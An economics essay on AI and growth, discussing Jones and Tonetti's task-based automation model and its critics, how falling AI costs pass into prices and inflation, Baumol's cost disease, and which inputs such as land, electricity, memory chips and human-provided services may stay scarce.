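The formula understates the gain from automating cognitive work because it assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the jobs machines still can't do and become as good at them as the people already there, labour in those jobs doubles. The gain then rises from 19 to 48 percent with σ = 0.3, or from 50 to 100 percent with σ = 0.5. An accountant may take years to become a competent electrician, so the gain in the first few years probably lies between the lower and higher figures for each σ.

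The formula also treats AI as a better version of today's software, confined to the tasks that software already does. If cheap AI takes over other tasks, *s* rises, and in the long run this matters much more than making the original 2 percent free.

### How well do tasks substitute for one another?

Nobody has measured σ directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how firms respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Firms can rely more on the tasks that machines already do, or they can give machines new tasks. The studies measure both responses, but σ covers only the first, so the estimates are an upper limit on σ.

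Published estimates of σ are mostly below one. A survey of the literature by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors puts the average at 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti add that computing's share of American income has fallen since 2000 even though computing power grew enormously, as expected if σ is below one.

The evidence rules out the most extreme columns of the table but cannot settle which of the others is right. Free cognitive work would multiply output by 2.6 if σ is 0.7, but only by 1.19 if σ is 0.3. The preferred value of σ has also fallen. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) used a baseline of 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in the March draft, and by July the blog Bayesian Investor was quoting 0.2 from the paper. The lower value may explain why Conversable Economist reports, from the published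 version of Jones's essay, that replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when *s* is one half and σ is 0.2.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

Before looking ahead, Jones and Tonetti ask how much past growth came from automation. This requires the share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical office records. They considered hiring research assistants to study each industry's history, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

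For each industry, ChatGPT first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed in 1950 as well as today. "Exterior painting" counts for car factories, for example, although robots now do it. ChatGPT then estimated, decade by decade, what percentage of each task was automated, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates across tasks. For American private business, the average rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

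If these figures are right, weak links are already visible in the income statistics. Machines did about four fifths of tasks in 2023, but their owners received only 42 percent of income, because the tasks that machines do well become cheap and the money goes to the tasks that remain scarce.

The accounting splits productivity growth into two parts:

$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K\,m$$

Here *b* is baseline growth, from people getting better at their tasks and everything outside the model, *s<sub>K</sub>* is capital's share of income, and *m* is how much faster machines improve than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate *b* from labour productivity, which by their measure grew 2.3 percent a year. Part of that growth came from automation, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year, which leaves at most −0.1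 percent for *b*. Total factor productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The official data already exclude the effect of more schooling, which makes it less surprising that people have hardly improved at anything in 70 years. Jones and Tonetti suggest imagining a graduate of 1950 and one of today writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not do much better.

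They then model a history in which automation freezes in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they really did, but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950. At least 87 percent of later productivity growth in private business disappears. Machines get so good at their old tasks that those tasks cost almost nothing, capital's share of income falls to nearly zero, and further improvement barely matters. For individual industries, the freeze starts in 1987, except in agriculture, where it starts in 1950. Productivity growth falls by at least half in retail, software and car making, by 28 percent in agriculture and by 20 percent in computers.

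News that an AI system has gone from good to superb at programming therefore implies little extra output if programming is already cheap. Output rises much more when AI starts doing something that people had to do before.

The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent with σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have shrunk without further automation. ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is a bigger worry. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that freezing automation would have reduced productivity growth much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT "the key 'weak link' in our results". They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but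 this would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

### Two simulations

To project future output, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too. They assume ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and co-authors measured.

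One simulation assumes that past trends in American business continue, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other assumes that the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster. Each simulation has three versions. In the first, machines eventually do every task. In the second, the share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the third, people always do 3 percent of tasks.

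The newest results are in Jones's slides from May 2026. These figures are for the middle version, in which machines eventually do nearly everything:

| | Automation as in US business | Automation as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2040 | 2.3% | 13% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Income per person later on, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.15 times in 2060 | 23.5 times in 2050 |

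The slow simulation has changed fairly little between drafts, with extra income by 2060 of 19 percent in the January draft, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in May. The fast one has changed more, with growth in 2040 rising from just under 10 percent in March to 13 percent in May. In the March draft of the fast simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. Both simulations start in 2020, and the fast one begins with growth of 4.7 percent a year. The American economy did not follow that path, so the dates in the right-hand column are better read as years after such a change begins.

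In the slow simulation, the three versions are almost indistinguishable for about 75 years, then diverge sharply. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. In an earlier version of the numbers in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised by Balsinde (2026), this takes about two centuries. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, and almost all income goes to workers. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. So if automation continues at its historical pace, we won't be able to tell from growth figures over the next few decades which of these futures is coming.

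Whether growth explodes in the middle version depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output through ideas and automation. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates without limit. They give a rough way to read Φ from the data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + 1.43\,x}{3}$$

Here *x* is the automation rate in percent, 0.5 is the yearly improvement of people, 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ) with σ = 0.3, and 3 is the growth rate of total output. Φ is just under 1 at private business's automation rate of 1.7 percent, and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent.

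The first of these is close to the threshold of 1, with Φ at 0.95 in the full model. With population growing 1 percent a year, growth would slowly approach 19 percent. If the automation rate were 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, the rough formula would put Φ above 1 and growth would eventually explode. ChatGPT's estimates are far less precise than that, so we can't tell from the slow simulation whether growth would eventually explode. The simulation's forecast for the next few decades is more reliable, because growth builds up very slowly when Φ is just above or just below 1.

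Even a high Φ takes time to have its effect. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite after

$$t = \frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g_0}$$

years, where *g*<sub>0</sub> is growth at the start. With the March draft's figures for the fast simulation, a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 percent, that is about 22 years. The full model takes about 40 because weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

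### Would AI work on the weak links?

The model's critics mostly accept its logic but doubt that its numbers will hold once AI can do most cognitive work. Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that "there is nothing particularly 'AI' about the model." A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago, and its numbers come from decades before machines could hold a conversation.

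Coey's main objection is that real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. In the model, a new idea makes machines better at every task in the same proportion, so the tasks they do worst stay the worst. A low σ strengthens this objection, because the harder it is to do without a scarce task, the more a company can earn by automating it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains a mechanism of this sort, in which machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are poor substitutes, firms put more of their capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

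A defender of the model can reply that this incentive isn't new. Inventors have always tried to replace expensive labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate high-cost tasks first. The historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes that effort. Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long a weak link can persist. Whoever solved the problem stood to make a fortune, yet more than twenty years have passed since the American defence research agency DARPA ran a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

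I don't think this reply is conclusive for superintelligence, since the inventors in the historical record were all human and there were never many of them. But it does show that a strong incentive isn't enough to remove bottlenecks, and that the optimists' case depends on AI being much better than people at removing them.

Coey also objects that the model has only one kind of idea, so it leaves out the software loop that Davidson and colleagues study, in which better AI speeds up AI research. AI may also change the research process itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If so, the model shouldn't rely on how hard ideas have been to find in the past. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input, whose number grows with investment in AI. This would matter most if they could do the tasks that ordinary machines are very bad at. If they could do only the easy tasks,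 they would be one more kind of capital. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

Coey was responding to the January draft, which had only the slow simulation. The March draft added a simulation based on the computer industry, which partly answers Coey's criticism because growth of 13 percent is not business as usual. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mix of them. Jones also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

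Bayesian Investor thinks even the fast simulation is too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The model assumes that a long tail of tasks will stay hard to automate, as they have been for a century. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people are likely to keep for decades include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, because AI systems now apply what they learn on one task to others and general-purpose robots will follow. The industry data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

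On this view σ matters less than the automation rate, and some arithmetic supports that. With σ = 0.3, making all labour free, including physical work, would at first raise output by only 60 percent, because the stock of existing machines would limit production. But the economy could then build more machines, so a low σ would no longer tie growth to the number of workers. Other shortages could still hold back growth, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them.

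Estimates of σ from an economy without AGI may therefore still be useful for one with AGI, because how badly a parcel company needs both sorting and driving has little to do with whether people or machines do them. A superintelligence might raise σ somewhat by finding ways around a scarce task, for instance by replacing doorstep delivery with lockers. We have much less reason to expect the historical automation rate to last, because it depends directly on what machines could do at the time.

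In the model, as long as labour's share of income stays roughly steady, income per person grows by about 0.5 percent a year plus 1.43 times the automation rate, which is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of 30 percent a year would require an automation rate of about 20 percent. That is twelve times the historical rate for American business and about five times the computer industry's. The required rate would be about 15 percent with σ at 0.5 and about 24 percent with σ at 0.2, so reaching it would be hard at any plausible σ. At 20 percent a year, machines would take over half of the tasks people still do in a little over three years, and half of the remainder in the same time again. Companies would have to build new machines fast enough to keep up.

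## Which prices fall, and how far?

When one input becomes almost free, the other inputs still cost as much as before, so the finished good does not become almost free. How far its price falls depends on how much of its cost is work that AI can do, whether producers can use less of the other inputs, and how much of the saving sellers keep.

### From a cheaper input to a cheaper good

A shop that writes, designs and prints brochures might spend 100 dollars on a batch: 60 on the cognitive work of writing and design, 25 on energy, paper and ink, and 15 on premises. When the price of one input changes by a small percentage, the cost of the batch changes by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If writing and design get 10 percent cheaper, the batch gets 0.6 × 10, or 6 percent, cheaper. When several inputs change in price at once, their effects add up. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial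 intelligence and monetary policy*, weights inputs in the same way to track firms' costs across a whole economy.

This rule fails for large changes, because an input's share of cost shrinks as the input gets cheaper. If writing and design become 99 percent cheaper, their cost falls from 60 dollars to 60 cents, and the batch costs 40.60 dollars, about 41 percent of its old price. A further 99 percent cut saves only 59 cents. Paper, energy and premises still cost 40 dollars, so better AI can't bring the total below that while the shop keeps working the same way.

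But the shop can change how it works. With design almost free, it can have AI try hundreds of layouts to fit the text on fewer pages, and it no longer needs desks for designers. In effect it uses more of the cheap input to save on the expensive ones. If *s* is the share of cognitive work in the original cost, *x* is its new price as a fraction of the old one and ε is the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and the other inputs, then

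$$\frac{p'}{p} = \left(s\,x^{1-\varepsilon} + 1 - s\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

For the brochure shop, this gives the following costs per batch, in dollars:

| Price of cognitive work, compared with today | ε = 0 (no redesign) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| 10% | 46 | 35 | 25 |
| 1% | 41 | 21 | 6 |
| Free | 40 | 16 | 0 |

The first row hardly depends on ε, so we can learn little about how low the price can fall by watching how firms respond to modest savings. The value in the bottom right-hand corner is unrealistic because a printed brochure needs some paper, no matter how good the designer is.

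Suppliers use cognitive work too. If it makes up a third of the 25 dollars the shop spends on energy, paper and ink, that cost falls to about 17 dollars once the suppliers' cognitive work is also 99 percent cheaper. The batch then costs 32 dollars instead of 41, even without redesign. The floor can also rise if data centres bid up the price of electricity or land.

The most radical redesign is to stop printing and send customers a web page. This removes nearly all the paper and most of the premises, but a web page is a different product, and some customers will still want something printed to hand out at a trade fair.

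### The price of light

Artificial light became cheap through this kind of replacement. In 1996 William Nordhaus published a history of its price per 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. In 1800 an ordinary worker had to work about 5.4 hours to buy that much light from tallow candles. In 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second of work. The price in money fell from about 40 cents to about a tenth of a cent, while most other prices rose.

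The price of light could not have fallen this far if candlemakers had merely worked for free, because candles would still have cost as much as their tallow. Gas, kerosene and electricity each replaced the previous fuel and removed the limit that its cost had placed on the price. This took almost two centuries, however, and a superintelligence that designed a better lamp in an afternoon would still need someone to build the power stations.

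Price statistics left out most of the fall in the price of light. Statisticians compared candles with candles and later bulbs with bulbs, so they didn't count the large savings from switching between them. Nordhaus estimated that conventional methods overstated the change in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Coey (2025) thinks the important question about AI is in how many other industries prices will fall as they did in lighting.

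### How fast is AI itself getting cheaper?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives an example. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

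Better chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. That alone would have cut the cost of a question by less than half over those 18 months. The rest must have come mainly from more efficient models and software, or from lower profit margins.

Costs fall fastest for new abilities. The cost of achieving a given score drops 66 percent a quarter when AI first reaches it, but only 32 percent a quarter two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye suggest is that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Earlier, in March 2025, Epoch AI found yearly falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score, and warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

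A price index for the whole market shows a much slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied 21,024 list prices for text and code models. Sellers quote these prices per token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. After adjusting for the models' capability, Zhu finds that prices fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Half of the decline came in two months when important new models arrived, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

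The two results differ partly because Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu estimates how the price of capability changed across all the models on sale. Roodman's figure better describes buyers who switch whenever a cheaper model appears. Zhu also measures prices per token, and a newer model may need more or fewer tokens to answer the same question. Zhu's data do not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but they include only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch's comparison of the cheapest options, so they cannot refute Roodman's result.

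Zhu's work also shows how official statistics could understate the fall in AI prices, as they did with lighting. Suppose a model costs 10 dollars all year, and in June a rival twice as good appears at the same price. An index that follows each model separately records no change. Such an index shows AI prices falling only 7 percent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the same approach for software in its consumer price index.

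Some of the test questions used to adjust prices for quality may have leaked into the data used to train newer models, which would exaggerate those models' improvement. When Zhu left out six suspect tests, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in prices became much smaller under two of the three methods.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that using AI for real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and the cost of these probably falls more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, noted that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts. If so, prices could rise again when the money runs out, even if the technology keeps improving.

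The brochure shop's batch ends up at 41 dollars under either estimate, unless the shop changes how it works. The estimates differ in how long that takes. Cognitive work that AI can already do gets 99 percent cheaper in under two years at Roodman's rate and in about nine years at Zhu's.

### Who keeps the saving?

If many shops compete and all can use the same AI, they undercut one another until the price of a batch falls with its cost, to about 41 dollars. A shop without competitors doesn't face this pressure, though it may still cut its price to sell more.

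Suppose a monopolist charged 120 dollars when the batch cost 100. Its markup, the amount by which price exceeds cost, was 20 percent. How far it lowers the price after its cost falls to 40.60 depends on how its customers respond to prices:

- If each extra dollar on the price always loses it the same number of customers, the most profitable response is to pass on half the saving. The price falls to about 90 dollars and the markup rises to 122 percent.
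- If each extra percent on the price always loses it the same percentage of sales, the most profitable markup stays at 20 percent. The price falls to about 49 dollars.

So a monopoly does not always keep the savings from AI. Buyers lose out when the markup rises, which is more likely if a licence, a patent or a well-known brand keeps competitors away. For instance, a law that lets only licensed professionals sign a document could keep its price high long after AI can write it.

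The saving might also go to the company that supplies the AI. If only one company had a system that could do the shop's writing and design, it could charge 59 dollars for work that used to cost 60, and the price of brochures would hardly fall. Prices for new AI abilities have fallen rapidly, which suggests that AI companies have not been able to do this for long. A company with a superintelligence that no competitor could match for years could keep its prices high for much longer.

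*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models an AI provider, the firms that adapt its model, and the final buyers. As computing gets cheaper, the provider and the buyers gain, but profits can fall for the firms in between, such as software companies that add little to the provider's model.

Automated pricing could slow the fall in prices. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) studies AI sellers that set prices by algorithm, sometimes using outdated information about competitors. In one of its cases, prices fell by less than costs. The paper tests only one size of cost reduction, so it gives no general figure for the share of savings that reaches buyers.

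### Prices in industries that use AI

In 2022 and 2023, prices in American industries that used AI heavily rose about 2 percent a year more slowly than in other industries, according to a research summary from the BEA, the agency that compiles American GDP. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) links some of the difference to lower labour and materials costs. Swedroe, who writes about investment research, describes a study in which producer price inflation is 0.3 to 0.6 points lower when the share of firms using AI is 10 percentage points higher. The effect is strongest in services.

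These are correlations, and industries that adopt AI early may differ in other ways that keep their prices down. The effects are also small compared with the fall in the price of AI. If cognitive work makes up half of an industry's costs, that work has to become only 4 percent cheaper to lower the industry's prices by 2 percent. Even on Zhu's slower estimate, AI gets cheaper ten times as fast. The most likely reason for the gap is that people still did nearly all of the cognitive work in 2022 and 2023, so cheaper AI affected only a small part of firms' costs. Prices for particular services, such as translating a manual, may also have fallen much more than the industry averages.

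AI has raised some prices because building data centres takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which other buyers also need. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) finds the clearest signs of these increases in producer prices, including those for semiconductors. Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* reports that the consumer price index for computer software and accessories rose by a record 17 percent in the year to June 2026, and that Apple has raised MacBook prices. Wallace, writing for CNN, reports an estimate that AI-related inflation costs the average American household about 375 dollars a year.

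The 17 percent figure doesn't mean that software has become a worse deal, because the BLS does not adjust software prices for quality and the index can leave out improvements that arrive with new products. But a laptop that costs more because data centres have bought up the memory chips really is more expensive. Because the spending comes first, prices can rise during the building boom even if AI eventually lowers them.

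### Baumol's cost disease

Some prices may rise because of progress elsewhere in the economy. William Baumol explained how in the 1960s, and economists now call the effect Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose wages are the only cost of making chairs and looking after children. A factory worker makes 10 chairs a day, which sell for 20 dollars each, and earns 200 dollars. A nursery worker looks after five children and also earns 200 dollars, so a day of care costs 40 dollars per child, the price of two chairs. New tools then double the factory worker's output to 20 chairs a day. If chairs still sell for 20 dollars, factories compete for workers until the wage reaches 400 dollars. Nursery workers start leaving to make chairs, so the nursery has to pay 400 dollars too. Each nursery worker still looks after five children, so a day of care now costs 80 dollars per child, the price of four chairs.

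The price of care has doubled relative to chairs, although the nursery's work hasn't changed. Nobody in the example is worse off, because a day's wage still buys five days of care and now buys twice as many chairs.

Coey uses houses and computer code instead. Coey assumes that labour is the only input, that builders' productivity stays constant, and that programmers' productivity grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years, the price of a house measured in code is multiplied by *e<sup>gt</sup>*. If *g* is 20 percent a year, a house costs 7.4 times as much code after ten years, though it takes the same amount of work to build.

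People can avoid some of these price rises by buying something else. Baumol's original example was a string quartet, which needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, but most people now listen to recordings instead. Substitutes won't help buyers who want a person to do the work, as some parents will for child care.

AGI could remove the competition for workers that drives the classic version. If robots make the chairs, the factory can double its output without hiring anyone, and the nursery has no reason to raise wages. People who lose their jobs may even apply to the nursery and push wages down. But the people who own the robots may want more nannies, which would push wages up.

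The balance between these forces is easy to work out if wages are the only cost. Each worker then earns the total spending on care divided by the number of workers. Suppose a town spends 2,000 dollars a day on ten carers, who look after five children each:

| | Spending on care | Carers | Daily wage | Price of a day of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 40 |
| Displaced workers join, spending unchanged | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
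| Displaced workers join, spending doubles | 4,000 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Displaced workers join, rich buyers quadruple spending | 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 80 |

*What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025) considers the bottom row a real possibility. Rich people already spend freely on restaurants and nannies. The owners of AI companies and a few highly paid workers might spend much of their new wealth the same way. Everyone else would then have what the article calls "selective abundance". Factory goods and digital entertainment would cost almost nothing, but a former office worker who took a job in catering might afford fewer restaurant meals than before.

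Training requirements and licences would make higher prices for care more likely, because they would slow displaced workers' entry into care work. If robots could do this work too, the price could not stay far above the cost of running a robot, except for customers who insisted on a person.

### The general price level

Child care can become more expensive relative to chairs while both prices rise, or while both fall. Which happens depends largely on the central bank, which influences total spending through interest rates and usually aims for inflation of about 2 percent a year.

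Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI makes cheaper, and their prices fall 10 percent in a year. For average inflation to be 2 percent, other prices have to rise 14 percent. Relative prices would change by the same amount if the things AI makes cheaper fell 21 percent and other prices stayed the same, but the general price level would then drop by more than 10 percent. People might complain about inflation in the first case and deflation in the second, although relative prices would be the same in both.

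Lenzu works with a standard model of inflation used at central banks:

$$\pi_t = \lambda\,m_t + \beta\,E_t[\pi_{t+1}]$$

Here π is inflation, *m* is how far firms' real costs are above their normal level, λ is how strongly those costs feed into prices, and the last term is the inflation that firms expect next period, discounted slightly by β. Productivity gains from AI reduce *m*. Competition for scarce chips and specialists raises it, as does extra spending by people who expect AI to make them rich. AI may also change λ by changing how firms set their prices. Overall, AI could either raise or lower inflation.

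Costs may rise in the early years because firms have to reorganise before AI saves them money. Lenzu warns that this could push up inflation while excitement about AI inflates share prices. Raising interest rates to fight inflation might then set off a financial crisis, and lowering them would make inflation worse.

Central banks could also misread falling inflation. If inflation is falling because people are spending too little, the usual remedy is to cut interest rates. But if it is falling because AI has made production cheaper while investment is booming, a cut could overheat the economy. *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* argues that a central bank that failed to recognise explosive growth would set interest rates too low, and inflation would take off. Lenzu advises paying more attention to firms' actual costs and pricing decisions, because the usual estimates of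 an economy's spare capacity become less reliable when AI keeps changing what it can produce.

American policymakers already face a version of this problem. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold prices down in the long run, according to Schwab. Yet producer prices rose 4.7 percent in the year to July 2026, according to BLS's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026), for many reasons besides AI. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, raised another difficulty in a speech reported by Axios. Lower interest rates encourage spending, which helps people who lost their jobs because customers were spending too little, but if AI took their jobs, the extra spending may mostly raise prices.

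## What stays scarce when intelligence is cheap?

When AI makes most work cheap, people have more money left for the things it can't make and bid up their prices. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, human attention and care among the things that may stay scarce. Some would stay scarce longer than others, because building enough factories ends a shortage of chips but not of seafront land.

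### Economic rent

Economic rent is what the owner of an input earns beyond the amount needed to keep that input in use. Suppose a region has 100 sites with a grid connection strong enough for a data centre or a large factory, and nobody can add more. Keeping a site ready costs its owner 10,000 dollars a year. The region produces 100 million dollars of output a year, and firms spend 2 percent of it on sites. Each site therefore brings in 20,000 dollars, half of it rent. If AI raises output tenfold and firms still spend 2 percent of it on sites, each site brings in 200,000 dollars, and the rent rises to 190,000 dollars without the owners doing anything.

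Whether firms go on spending 2 percent depends on the elasticity of substitution between sites and everything else:

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly price of a site after output grows tenfold | Share of output spent on sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 0.6% |

In the top row, the site owners end up with a fifth of the region's income. In the bottom row, they get richer, but the rest of the region gets richer faster.

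### Land, minerals and electricity

Land comes closest to being fixed in supply, because nobody can make more of it in the places people want. But Philip Trammell points out in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) that farming has used less and less land to produce the same amount of food. A superintelligence could reduce the need for land further with better crops and taller buildings, but it couldn't add land next to a city centre.

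Mines take years to open because companies have to find the ore, get permits and dig. AI could speed up the search and design products that don't need the scarcest metals. Mining is only 1.2 percent of American GDP, so mineral owners are far from taking a large share of national income. But inventions can also make a mineral more valuable. Oil was once just lamp fuel, and its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold, because people found uses for it in cars, jet engines and plastics.

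Energy is plentiful, but power stations and power lines are in short supply. On the American grid run by PJM Interconnection, wholesale power cost 54 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, Utility Dive reports. In the first seven months of 2026, average load was only 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier, but wholesale power cost 46 percent more, at $116.53 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026).

Data centres caused some of this price rise, though probably not most of it. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power station owners to have their plants available in a later year. The grid's independent market monitor calculates that existing and forecast data centres added 10.48 dollars per megawatt-hour to the price through these auctions. This effect accounts for at most 28 percent of the total rise of 37 dollars. Data centres also raised energy and transmission costs, which the monitor's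 figure leaves out.

The auctions also show how slowly supply responds. PJM fell about 210 megawatts short of its target for the 2026–27 delivery year. For 2028–29 it fell 6,831 megawatts short, even though the price hit the legal cap of $325 per megawatt-day, BTW Media reports. A higher price might have attracted more supply, so the shortfall may reflect the cap as well as slow construction. Much of the demand is also a forecast. Data centres added $6.5 billion to the cost of the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive attributes $6.2 billion of that to data centres not yet built. If they never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

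A superintelligence could design better reactors, solar panels and cables, and perhaps run the grid with less spare capacity. It would still need crews or robots to build and install them, and permission to do so.

### Chips and factories

In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, was 369 percent higher than a year earlier. Shipments rose only about 4 percent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The price of one standard chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

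Most of that extra money is rent, since the factories were already running and produced only slightly more memory than before. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) expected Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about 300 billion dollars of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, 65 percent more than in the whole previous decade. Phone buyers are paying part of it. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) cites a forecast that the average smartphone will cost 27.6 percent more in 2026 and that makers will ship 16.7 percent fewer phones.

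This rent, unlike the rent on a seafront, should attract competitors until it disappears, but suppliers expect the shortage to last into 2028 or longer. Some of the delay may be deliberate. Burke and colleagues accuse the three companies of using long contracts with a few large customers to stop prices from falling as they usually do after a boom. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are restricting shipments even though price growth has slowed.

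AI processors have become scarcer too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. Trammell, a guest on the show, said that computing got cheaper for decades partly because people kept running out of valuable uses for it. As AI models improve, an hour on the same chip can do more valuable work, so buyers will pay more for it.

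A superintelligence could probably ease the chip shortage more than any other physical limit, by designing better chips, writing software that needs less memory and eventually running the factories. But each improvement in AI would also give people more reasons to buy chips, so the shortage could continue even after several rounds of new factories are built.

### Goods that need a person

Some things stay scarce because a machine's version would be a different product. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, describes a "relational sector" in the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* In this sector, a person's involvement is part of what the buyer pays for. Imas includes teachers, nurses, therapists and child carers as well as artists. Some jobs might be only partly relational. If software did a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, patients might still pay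 extra to hear the result from a person.

The supply of goods that buyers want people to provide can't grow much, because there are only so many people and their hours are limited. A superintelligence couldn't get round this by doing the work better, since these buyers would object to a machine however good its work was.

Imas argues that AI will increase demand for relational goods by making people richer. American households in the top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. (It also brought back comfortable seats and ceramic cups, so the baristas may not deserve all the credit.)

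Surveys suggest that people value human involvement in creative work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which people liked the same paintings or music less after hearing that a machine had made them. In a Columbia Business School exercise, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 percent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised their valuations only when they saw AI-labelled art alongside it.

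The preference for human work is harder to find when people have to give something up for it. *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes research by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College, who told some readers that a person had written a short story and others that AI had. They found no difference in how much money or work the two groups would give for the story, even among the 36 percent of readers who said they valued human writing more.

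In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market with 1,025 participants. Some participants instructed an AI coding agent to improve simple computer games. For other games, an AI gave the instructions. Buyers then offered real money to play. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Buyers also offered less for games by professionals from creative industries than for the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed each game made no measurable difference to the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did.

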